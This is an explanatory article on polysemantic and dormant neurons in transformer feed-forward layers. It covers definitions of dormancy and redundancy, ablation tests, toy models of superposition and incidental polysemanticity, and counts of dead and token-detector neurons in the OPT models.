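# Polysemantic and dormant neurons in large transformers: are quiet units redundant, or do they carry useful features?

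## Feed-forward neurons, and what polysemantic and dormant mean

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part works on each token separately and contains the units called neurons. Even Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 239,616 neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

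Many feed-forward neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and many are dormant, meaning they are at or near zero on almost all text. Both properties make it hard for researchers to find out what the neurons do. They suggest that much of the network may be spare, but they can also be explained if the same neurons carry information the model needs. Deciding between these explanations requires careful definitions, because "dormant" and "redundant" each cover several conditions that need different tests.

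### The feed-forward block

At each token, the model holds a vector of numbers called the residual stream. This vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward parts so far, as described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. Later layers take their input from this sum.

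Call the vector that enters a feed-forward block x. (Models rescale it first, and some add constant terms; neither matters here.) The plain block multiplies x by a matrix U, applies a function f to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix D:

FFN(x) = f(xU)D

Each number that comes out of f is the activation of one neuron. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, rewrite the equation as a sum over neurons:

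aᵢ = f(x · uᵢ)

FFN(x) = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here uᵢ is column i of U and dᵢ is row i of D. The dot product x · uᵢ measures how far the input x points along uᵢ, and f turns the result into the activation aᵢ. The neuron then adds aᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. The activation changes from token to token, but the output weights dᵢ are fixed after training, so the neuron can only change how much of dᵢ it adds.

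Most current models use a gated block instead. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models with the most common variant, SwiGLU. The gated block has a third matrix, G. In the same letters, the equation that Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, give is:

FFN(x) = (f(xG) ⊙ xU)D

aᵢ = f(x · gᵢ) × (x · uᵢ)

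The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and the factor f(x · gᵢ) is the gate. A gated neuron therefore has two sets of input weights and one set of output weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. Averaging the signed values hides this, because +3 on half the tokens and −3 on the other half average to zero.

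The activation function f determines whether a neuron can be exactly silent. ReLU, the older choice, replaces every negative number with zero. SiLU, or Swish, multiplies its input z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At z = −1, ReLU gives 0, SiLU gives −0.27 and GELU gives −0.16. At z = −5, SiLU still gives −0.03, while GELU is within about a millionth of zero. Both curves approach zero on the negative side without reaching it, which is why Szatkowski and colleagues say that modern models have no strictly zero activations. A "closed" gate, meaning one with a negative input, therefore still lets small values through, and both *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) and *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) find that these values affect what the model computes.

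### Why single neurons have a special status

The activations in the hidden layer form a vector, which we can describe along any set of axes. The axes that correspond to neurons deserve attention because of f.

Suppose the block had no f and computed only xUD. Ferrando and colleagues show that one could then insert a rotation O and its inverse, giving xUOO⁻¹D, without changing the output. Since each coordinate of the hidden layer can hold a different mixture while the output stays the same, no single coordinate in such a network has a particular meaning.

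With f in place, rotating the inputs before f and rotating back afterwards can change the result. For example, if two ReLU neurons have inputs 3 and −1, ReLU outputs 3 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes 2.83 and 1.41. ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged, so rotating back returns 3 and −1. The results differ because ReLU acts only along the neuron axes.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the term privileged basis for axes that the architecture singles out in this way. The neuron basis, which describes a hidden layer by its individual neurons, is privileged, while the residual stream has no such axes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, make the same distinction inside the block between the activations before the multiplication by D, which have a privileged basis, and the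 output after it, which does not.

This makes it sensible to ask what a neuron stands for, though there may not be a good answer. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Elhage and colleagues warn that features often don't line up with neurons, even where the basis is privileged.

The architecture also doesn't fix a neuron's scale. In a gated block, dividing uᵢ by ten and multiplying dᵢ by ten shrinks the activation to a tenth of its size without changing the function the network computes. The same holds for a plain ReLU block. The size of an activation is therefore a poor guide to how much the neuron contributes unless the output weights are also considered.

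### Polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) repeats a well-known example from 2017 of a neuron in an image model that responded to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. A neuron that responds to cats, dogs and foxes may not be polysemantic, because it may simply detect furry faces. Neuroscientists have long known of the same property in brains, which they call "mixed selectivity".

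Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and changing its activation also changes the model's behaviour in connection with both. Without the second condition, a neuron could count as polysemantic even if later layers used its response to only one of the concepts.

Polysemantic neurons occur in many models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found evidence of them. The number found depends on the method, though. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies one source of error, which is that inputs that seem to show two concepts may share a word form. A neuron that activates on "bank" in sentences about both loans and rivers looks polysemantic, but it may only detect the word.

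Whether a neuron looks polysemantic also depends on which of its activations are examined. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that gated neurons in Gemma 3 4B, another Google model, respond to coherent sets of inputs at their highest activations but to mixed sets across their full range. They also count each neuron as two units, one for positive values and one for negative values. Otherwise, a neuron with one clear meaning on each side of zero would look polysemantic.

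### Four kinds of quiet

The term "dormant neuron" comes from work on networks that learn to play video games and control simulated robots by trial and error. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) score each neuron by dividing its average absolute activation by the average for all neurons in its layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold, which they set at 0 in their first analyses and mostly at 0.1 in later experiments. A threshold of 0 includes only neurons that never activate, but any higher threshold groups together neurons that have little in common.

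Suppose a neuron has an output vector of length 1. Its activation is 5 on one token in 100,000, such as the name of a certain chemical, and 0 on every other token, so its average activation is 0.00005. If its weights were changed so that its activation was 0.00005 on every token, the average would be the same. With a layer average of 0.1, the neuron would score 0.0005 in both cases, far below the threshold of 0.1. But the original neuron adds a vector of length 5 when the chemical is named, which may determine what the model predicts next, while the altered neuron adds almost nothing on any token.

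The general term "dormant" covers neurons that are dead, rarely active or weakly active.

A dead neuron never activates on the data examined, so whether a neuron counts as dead depends on the data as well as the neuron. If mentions of the chemical fall at random, the invented neuron has a 90% chance of not activating in a sample of 10,000 tokens, a 37% chance in 100,000, and almost no chance in a million. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) deals with the same problem in sparse autoencoders, separate models that rebuild a layer's activations from a large learned set of directions. Dead units there are counted over windows of ten to fifty million tokens, because a count from a single batch often marks units for rare features as dead.

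A rarely active neuron activates on a small share of tokens, but may do so strongly. Its average activation obscures this pattern, so its maximum activation or a count of the tokens that activate it is more informative.

A weakly active neuron has small but nonzero activations. In a model with SiLU or GELU, almost every quiet neuron is weakly active by this definition, so "active" has to mean "above some cut-off", and the choice of cut-off can determine the result. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a neuron in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that is active on 70.9% of tokens with a cut-off of 0.1. Most of those activations cluster around 0.3. A smaller group lies above 1.5, and only that group corresponds to the function the study attributes to the neuron. With a cut-off of 1, the same neuron would count as active far less often.

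Some neurons are active but have little effect on the output, either because their output weights are tiny or because later layers cancel what they add. These neurons are not dormant, so counting activations will not find them. A neuron with small activations can still matter a good deal if its output weights are large. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) argues, again for networks trained by reinforcement learning, that the size of activations is an unreliable sign of dormancy, particularly when the activation function is not ReLU.

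Activation sparsity is the share of neurons at or near zero on a given token. It often comes up alongside dormancy but is a different quantity. If each token activates 500 of a layer's 10,000 neurons, and the set of 500 changes from one token to the next, the layer is 95% sparse on every token but may have no dormant neurons.

### Useless and duplicated neurons

A neuron is redundant if removing it leaves the model's outputs unchanged on the inputs the model is meant to handle. This can happen because the neuron does nothing or because other neurons do the same work. Removing any number of neurons that do nothing still leaves the outputs unchanged, but removing a neuron along with all its duplicates makes the model lose whatever they did.

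Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, made a similar division for image classifiers and small networks. They call a unit prunable if removing it barely changes the output. They use "redundant" more narrowly than the definition above, for a unit whose activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units in its layer. They proved by construction that a network can have either property without the other. A unit that isn't redundant is still prunable if its output weights are zero. Conversely, two units that always have the same activation a are redundant, but neither is prunable if their output weights are 10 and −9. Together they contribute a, so a single unit with weight 1 could replace both, but removing only one changes the output by nine or ten times a. Removing a neuron can therefore change the output substantially even when another neuron's activations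 closely match its own.

The usual test is ablation. Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero. This is simple, but Arora and colleagues note that it can produce activations unlike any in normal use. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a dataset, which removes only the neuron's variation from token to token.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results for the same neuron. *Hadamard Representation* (2024) describes units that get stuck at a constant value other than zero. Such a unit carries no information about the input, but its constant value times its output weights acts as a hidden bias, a fixed amount that the rest of the network has come to depend on. Zero ablation removes this bias and may do damage, while mean ablation leaves it in place and so changes nothing. For the invented chemical detector, the two methods give almost the same result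 because the neuron's average is so close to zero. The choice of test data matters more there, since either method will make the neuron look useless on text that never mentions the chemical.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap. Because there are more features than neurons, each neuron helps represent several features. Elhage and colleagues write that a small network may "noisily simulate" a larger, sparser one. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

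Under the training redundancy explanation, random starting weights and the course of optimisation, rather than a shortage of capacity, can leave some neurons useless, make others duplicates, and cause several features to share a neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on small models with at least as many neurons as features. In these models, random initialisation still puts several features on one neuron, and training keeps them there.

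In distributed coding, the network represents a feature across many neurons, which can happen even when there are no more features than neurons. For example, two gated neurons might represent one feature with activations (1, 1) and another with (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features and looks polysemantic, but a later layer can separate the features perfectly by adding and subtracting the activations. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) mentions this case, in which the features are merely rotated relative to the neurons, before turning to superposition. The terminology is not settled. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* argues that "distributed representations" covers two different ideas, one of which is superposition.

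The remaining explanation applies only to quiet neurons. Some of them may detect rare inputs and so be silent on most text.

These explanations can all hold in one model, and even for one neuron. A neuron might detect two rare features that share it because the model has too few neurons to give each its own, and also have a near-duplicate left over from training. We can hope to find out how much each explanation accounts for, and in which neurons.

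Removing a neuron can show whether it is useless, provided the test data include the inputs that activate it. It cannot distinguish superposition from accidental sharing, because several features depend on the neuron in both cases. Widening the layer is more informative, but a drop in sharing would fit both explanations, since extra neurons relieve a shortage of room and also make it less likely that two features land on the same neuron by chance. Sharing that persists when neurons clearly outnumber features would count against superposition. However, it is hard to tell when neurons outnumber features, because nobody has a full list of a large model's features and a wider layer may represent more of them.

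There is some early evidence on how width affects neurons. Casper and colleagues found that wider networks had more prunable units and more redundant units, in proportions that depended partly on the starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether common two-word phrases had a neuron whose strongest activation fell on them. In ordinary models, almost none did. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons and uses only a selection of them at each token, 20.1% of the phrases did. This is consistent with extra neurons becoming narrower detectors, but the models differ in more than width.

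Retraining a model from another seed starts it from different random weights. A neuron's position in the layer is arbitrary, so comparing the two trained models requires matching neurons by their responses or weights rather than by their index.

| Explanation | Remove the neuron | Widen the layer | Retrain from another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Several unrelated features get worse | Less sharing, unless the layer takes on new features | Similar features, in different combinations on each neuron |
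| Training redundancy | Useless: no change. Duplicated: little change until the copies go too. Shared by accident: several features get worse | More useless and duplicated neurons; less accidental sharing | Different neurons are useless, duplicated or shared |
| Distributed coding | A small loss on many features | Features stay spread over many neurons | Similar features, spread over neurons in a different way |
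| Detectors for rare inputs (quiet neurons only) | No change on ordinary text; a clear loss on the rare inputs | More detectors, for narrower inputs | Neurons with the same narrow responses reappear |

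## Theory and small models: how one neuron comes to serve several features

In a small network trained on artificial data, researchers choose the features and can see where the network represents each one, unlike in a large model. Elhage and colleagues used such networks to show that superposition can happen.

### More features than dimensions

In the basic experiment, each input is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then restore it:

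h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In this section f is the list of feature values f₁, f₂, …, fₙ and not the activation function. The vector h holds the m numbers, f′ is the reconstruction, and b is a list of constants learned in training. Column i of W, or wᵢ for short, is the direction that represents feature i. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, which means that the network reads feature i by taking the dot product of h with that same direction:

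wᵢ · h = fᵢ(wᵢ · wᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)

The first term is the feature's own signal. The second is interference from the other features, which is zero on every input only if their directions are at right angles to wᵢ. At most m directions in an m-dimensional space can all be at right angles to each other, so a network that represents more than m features there will have some interference.

Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f′ᵢ)². The importance Iᵢ sets how heavily errors on feature i count.

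Elhage and colleagues first trained a version without ReLU. It kept the m most important features and dropped the others, however sparse the features were. With ReLU, the network did the same when every feature was active on every input, but it began to store extra features as they became sparser. In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features were the first to share dimensions, initially in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon.

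ReLU matters because it removes negative interference. If only feature 1 is active and w₂ points away from w₁, the readout for feature 2 is negative, and ReLU sets it to zero, the correct value. A slightly negative b also removes small positive interference, but it shrinks the real signals too. Errors then come mostly from inputs where several features are active at once, and these inputs become very rare as sparsity increases.

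### Two features in one dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues work out the smallest case by hand in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. It has two independent features, each active (1) with probability p and inactive (0) otherwise. The network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
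| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) |

The readout fails only when both features are active. Its average squared error on each feature is therefore p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so the share of variance that the readout explains is

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.01 this is 0.99. A linear readout, which can only scale h and add a constant, does much worse. The covariance of f₁ with h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is exactly 0.5 for every p, and making the features rarer doesn't help.

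Researchers often test whether a layer represents a feature by fitting a linear probe, which predicts the feature from a weighted sum of the layer's activations. In this example, the probe would recover only half the variance of a feature that the network itself can decode almost perfectly.

The alternative to sharing is to store f₁ alone and always output 0 for f₂. The total error is then p, compared with 2p² for sharing. At p = 0.01, these errors are 0.01 and 0.0002, and sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half. Outputting the average value of f₂ instead of 0 slightly reduces the error from dropping the feature, so sharing is then better only when p is below one third.

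Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a version of this problem, varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. The networks switched abruptly between ignoring the second feature, sharing the dimension between both features, and giving the whole dimension to the second feature, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. The abrupt switches occur because each arrangement has its own error curve, and the best arrangement changes where two curves cross. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case without the constants b and found a fourth arrangement, in which both features point the same way and the network partly confuses them. It appears when the features are important but not sparse.

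Larger networks can have many features active at once, up to a limit. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of readout for on-or-off features, where it only has to identify which features are on. If the directions of n features are well spread out in d dimensions, the readout succeeds on almost all random combinations of up to about d/log n active features. It is guaranteed to succeed on every combination only up to about √d active features. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, these limits are roughly 700 and 100, leaving out constant factors.

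### Which features get room

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat superposition as a problem of dividing up a limited resource. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, which amounts to a dimension of its own. Each feature in an opposite pair has 1/2, each feature in the pentagon has 2/5, and a dropped feature has 0. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions.

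At the optimum, a little extra capacity lowers the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions with others. If it lowered the loss more for one feature than for another, moving capacity to the first would reduce the total loss. A feature gets a full dimension if even the last increment of capacity lowers the loss by more than this common amount, and it gets none if even the first increment would lower the loss by less. Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each increment lowered the loss more than the one before, the best allocation would represent some features fully and drop the rest.

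To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues used a network that computes something. The target is y = v₁f₁² + v₂f₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds up the squares. Squaring a sum creates products such as f₁f₂ that are not in the target. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

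(k − 1) Σᵢ(|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first part is the error on each feature's own contribution, and the second is the error from the unwanted products. The number k is the kurtosis, here the average of fᵢ⁴, and it is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. When k is high, the first part dominates, so representing more features lowers the total error even if they interfere.

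When the kurtosis k is 3 (the value for a normal distribution) or lower, each feature gets a full dimension or none. When k is above 3, a feature shares a dimension if its importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is a threshold that depends on how many features compete for how many neurons. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, k is 1.8/p, so features can share dimensions only when they are active less than 60% of the time. The lower limit on importance is 0.4λ at p = 0.3 and about 0.011λ at p = 0.01, where features whose importance differs by up to a factor of about 90 can all share.

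Many features of language are far rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know about people who are only modestly well known, and who must appear much less than once per million tokens.

### From storing features to computing with them

Unlike a feed-forward layer, the hidden layer of the basic toy model has no activation function. It only passes the features through a lower-dimensional space and, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis.

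As a first step towards a realistic layer, Elhage and colleagues added ReLU to the hidden layer, and features began to line up with individual neurons. With ten features and five neurons, the neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic as sparsity rose. But the task, copying a list, doesn't require ReLU, and networks that could learn positive constants used them to keep every neuron above zero, where ReLU has no effect.

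They therefore gave the network a task that requires ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature. The simplest solution uses two neurons per feature, because |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f). The network's 40 neurons would cover only 20 features this way, but when trained on 100 sparse features, it computed useful approximations for more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features stayed mostly monosemantic, while others were highly polysemantic. Many neurons gave one feature a large weight and others small weights. Such a neuron would look monosemantic at its strongest activations and mixed at weaker ones, which is what Shabalin and Piotrowski found in Gemma 3 4B.

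Scherlis and colleagues' network also computes, but because it adds up the squares of its neurons' values, rotating the neurons leaves the output unchanged. The network can therefore explain why features share dimensions, but not why particular features share a particular neuron.

Computing with features in superposition is harder than storing them, according to a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) that Shi and colleagues review. The number of rarely active features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m. But a network with a fixed number of layers of that width can compute at most about m²/log m functions if it must be able to handle any task in certain families of simple logical functions. This limit is still far larger than m, so theory allows neurons to be shared among many functions.

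Whether training finds such solutions is less clear. Shi and colleagues describe three studies of networks with 50 neurons that had to apply ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found a lower loss than a network could reach by computing 50 features perfectly and dropping the rest, which suggested that features were sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that this advantage depended on a side effect of the setup, which mixed some features into each other's targets. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the task without the mixing and found that the usual squared error led the network to serve half the features and drop the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, the network served every feature. Each feature used five to seven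 neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

So in this task, a small change in the loss determines whether one neuron serves several features. Language models train on a different loss, the error in predicting the next token, and we can't tell from these experiments whether that loss makes such sharing more or less likely.

### Sharing by chance

Neurons can also end up shared even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. Their network closely resembles the basic toy model but differs in three ways. It has at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ n), each training input contains only one feature, and the loss penalizes large activations.

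At the start, every feature has small random weights to every neuron. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, because larger weights improve the reconstruction. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero by the same fixed amount. Weights above a threshold therefore grow, while those below it shrink. The threshold rises during training until each feature has only one neuron left, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

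Any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, we should expect about n²/(2m) such collisions. In half of them, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and the neuron stops representing the one with the smaller weight. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs. The neuron goes positive for one feature and negative for the other, as in h = f₁ − f₂, so the features don't interfere and the neuron keeps representing both. This leaves about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

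For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and the results agreed well with the formula. The number falls slowly as the layer gets wider. It would take 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature, to bring the expected number down to one.

Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons has a similar effect, so the penalty is not the only possible cause. A more serious limitation is that no two features ever appear together in the training data, so sharing a neuron causes no errors. If features did appear together, the shared neuron would make errors, and training would favor separating them. Most unrelated features rarely coincide in real text, so the pressure to separate them may be weak, but these experiments don't measure how weak. The mechanism also needs neurons whose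 activations can be positive or negative, which includes gated neurons but not plain ReLU neurons.

### Rotated features and useful mixtures

Distributed coding can make neurons polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons each represent one feature and we rotate the code by 45 degrees, their values become:

neuron 1 = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

neuron 2 = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles. Shi and colleagues use this example to show that polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes, while superposition depends on the angles between the features.

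A ReLU layer can lose information when features are rotated relative to its neurons. Feature 2 alone makes neuron 1 negative, and ReLU sets it to zero. The layer then can't distinguish both features at strength 1 from feature 2 at strength 2, since it outputs 0 and 1.41 in both cases. This is one reason to expect features to line up with neurons. The reason is weaker if the neurons can be negative as well as positive, or if constants keep them above zero as in the copying experiment.

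Some computations need neurons that respond to more than one feature. If the neurons in a layer can only square their inputs, a network can multiply two features with the identity f₁f₂ = ((f₁ + f₂)² − (f₁ − f₂)²)/4. One neuron squares the sum and the other squares the difference, so each responds to both features even though there are as many neurons as features.

Neuroscientists study this sort of mixture in the brain as mixed selectivity, in which neurons encode combinations of variables, such as what an animal sees and which task it is doing. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a 2022 review, traces the term to work by Rigotti and colleagues on the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in complex tasks. The useful kind of mixing is nonlinear, meaning that a neuron's response to a combination isn't just the sum of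 its responses to the parts.

A neuron that mixes two features can help a later stage detect combinations of them. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, and the later stage has to detect when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of a and b can separate those cases from the rest. If we add a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is active only when both are 1, the answer is a + b minus twice that neuron's output. In superposition, by contrast, mixing is a side effect of representing more features than the space has dimensions.

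Shi and colleagues summarise the evidence of Rigotti and colleagues (2013), who resampled recordings from prefrontal neurons to simulate a larger population. Its activity varied along as many independent dimensions as the task allowed. A simulated population with the same amount of noise, in which each neuron responded to only one variable, varied along fewer. More dimensions let a linear readout pick out more groupings of the task conditions. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) argues that mixed codes also make information more reliable and efficient whatever the task, even if the readout isn't linear.

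Orhan and Ma (2015) found that mixing can make it harder to recover the separate stimuli from the responses of a population of neurons. In their main model, each neuron averages its responses to the two stimuli. In their numerical comparisons, this averaging reduced the accuracy of recovery more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses did. They suggest that mixing may suit tasks that need some function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves, which would fit with the benefit that Rigotti and colleagues describe.

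These results don't carry over directly to language models. As Shi and colleagues point out, every variable in the neuroscience models has a value on every trial, whereas most features in the toy models are absent most of the time. But the results show that a network may benefit from mixing variables in one neuron even when it has more than enough neurons to keep them separate.

Like the neuron that detects furry faces, the neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) may not be truly polysemantic, because it responds only to the combination of a and b.

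### Would a crowded layer leave neurons dead?

If a layer has too few neurons for its features, a neuron that never activates is wasted. This can be made exact in the model of Scherlis and colleagues, where extra capacity always lowers the loss as long as some features lack a full dimension. At the optimum, the capacities therefore add up to the number of neurons. A neuron with no input weights would lower the highest possible total by one, so the best network has no such neuron. This suggests that finding many dead neurons in a large model is evidence against superposition, but a model could have both for several reasons.

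One reply is that layers differ in how much capacity they need. The capacity argument applies to each layer separately, so a model might have unused neurons in some layers and too few neurons in others. If so, dead neurons should be concentrated in layers where each neuron serves few features. Finding many dead neurons and many heavily shared ones in the same layer would count against this reply.

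Features could be packed tightly in the residual stream while the feed-forward layer has room to spare, because the residual stream usually has several times fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. Much of the theory concerns storing features in a low-dimensional space without neurons, so it supports superposition in the residual stream more directly than among neurons.

Another possibility is that the silent neurons respond only to rare inputs. Elhage and colleagues suggest that most neurons are for specialised circumstances. For example, a neuron for German needn't activate on French text, and one for Harry Potter needn't activate on scientific papers. This is plausible, but it does not follow from superposition. In the toy models, rare features share space most readily. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in the pentagon rarer than the others, it took up less space, and when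 they made it rare enough, the network dropped it. By this logic, a neuron reserved for one rare feature makes sense only if that feature matters a great deal when it appears.

However, a neuron can be quiet and still serve many features. If it responds to 100 unrelated features that each appear on one token in 100,000, it is active on about 0.1% of tokens. The capacity argument rules out neurons that do nothing, but not neurons that are rarely active. Based on that argument, we would expect many rarely active neurons to be polysemantic.

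The last reply is that real training may not reach the optimum. If a ReLU neuron's input is negative on all the training data, its activation and slope are zero, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is also zero, even if using the neuron would lower the loss. Finding the best arrangement is hard even in tiny networks. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity for their experiment with ten features and five ReLU neurons, and showed the one with the lowest loss. Developers of large language models do not select from repeated training runs on this scale. This reply makes superposition compatible with dead neurons, but it also makes them uninformative about whether superposition occurs, because imperfect training could explain any number of them.

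Accidental sharing predicts that dead and polysemantic neurons will occur in the same layer. In the toy model of Lecomte and colleagues, each feature ends up on one neuron, and a neuron can hold at most two features, one for each sign. When there are as many neurons as features, each pair of features that shares a neuron leaves another neuron empty. With 256 features and 256 neurons, for example, 64 shared neurons hold 128 features, the other 128 features occupy one neuron each, and 64 neurons remain empty. This prediction is only as reliable as the toy model.

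A rotated code, which spreads each feature over many neurons, should instead leave few neurons silent, because each neuron is active whenever any of its features is. Neurons that respond only to combinations of features would often be quiet. If two features are independent and each appears on 1% of tokens, a neuron that activates only when both are present is active on one token in 10,000.

Evidence from trained models has not settled which account is right. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Liu and colleagues (2025), who predicted from a toy model that loss should fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width, when features are strongly superposed. In openly available language models, they estimated that loss falls in proportion to 1/m^0.91, which is close to the prediction. But they treated tokens as the features and studied the model's final step, which turns the residual stream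 into predictions, so their result is little evidence about feed-forward neurons.

In a September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues compare superposition, rotated features, and redundancy from training noise as possible causes of polysemanticity. They conclude that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. Toy models can show that a mechanism works, but not how common it is. To show superposition in a real layer, researchers would have to recover more features than the layer has dimensions, and finding polysemantic neurons, however many, is not enough.

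## Counting how often neurons fire

The most direct way to find quiet neurons is to run a trained model on a lot of text and record when each neuron fires. In a plain ReLU block, a neuron fires when its activation is above zero, so researchers don't have to choose a cut-off. They can then see which neurons are dead on that text and which are rarely active. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis applied this method to a whole family of models in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024).

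### Dead neurons in the OPT models

Voita and colleagues studied OPT, a family of open ReLU models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted dead neurons using over 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, legal texts, medical abstracts, proceedings of the European Parliament, mathematics problems and computer code.

In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead, meaning they never fired. Dead neurons occurred only in the first half of the network. Apart from the 350M model, which had no dead neurons, larger models had more of them, and their live neurons fired less often. Live neurons fired most rarely in the layers with the most dead neurons.

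Many of the live neurons in the first half of the network fired on only a few different tokens. Voita and colleagues counted how many different tokens accounted for 95% of each neuron's firings. In the largest models, the count was five or fewer for a substantial share of the neurons.

Some of these neurons are token detectors, which fire on particular tokens whatever comes before them. To qualify, a neuron had to fire at least 95% of the time that each of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its firings. The 66B model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons. Most detected variants of a single word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter.

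Each layer of the 66B model had detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but successive layers mostly covered different tokens, and together they covered more than 10,000. For over 80% of the detectors, the output vector pointed away from the detected tokens. These neurons remove information about the current token from the residual stream, and often also promote likely next tokens. A neuron that fires only on "weather" is silent on most text, but it has a specific effect when the word appears.

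### Neurons that fire at certain positions

While looking for dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed some that fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. They then searched for neurons whose firing depended strongly on position. For each neuron, they calculated the mutual information between position and firing, which measures how much knowing the position helps predict whether the neuron fires. They kept the neurons that scored above 0.05.

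Some of these neurons switch on and off over regular ranges of positions. The second layer of the 125M model has ten such neurons, which together cover all 2,048 positions, and none of the ten is redundant. Larger models don't have such regular patterns, and their positional neurons mark broader ranges.

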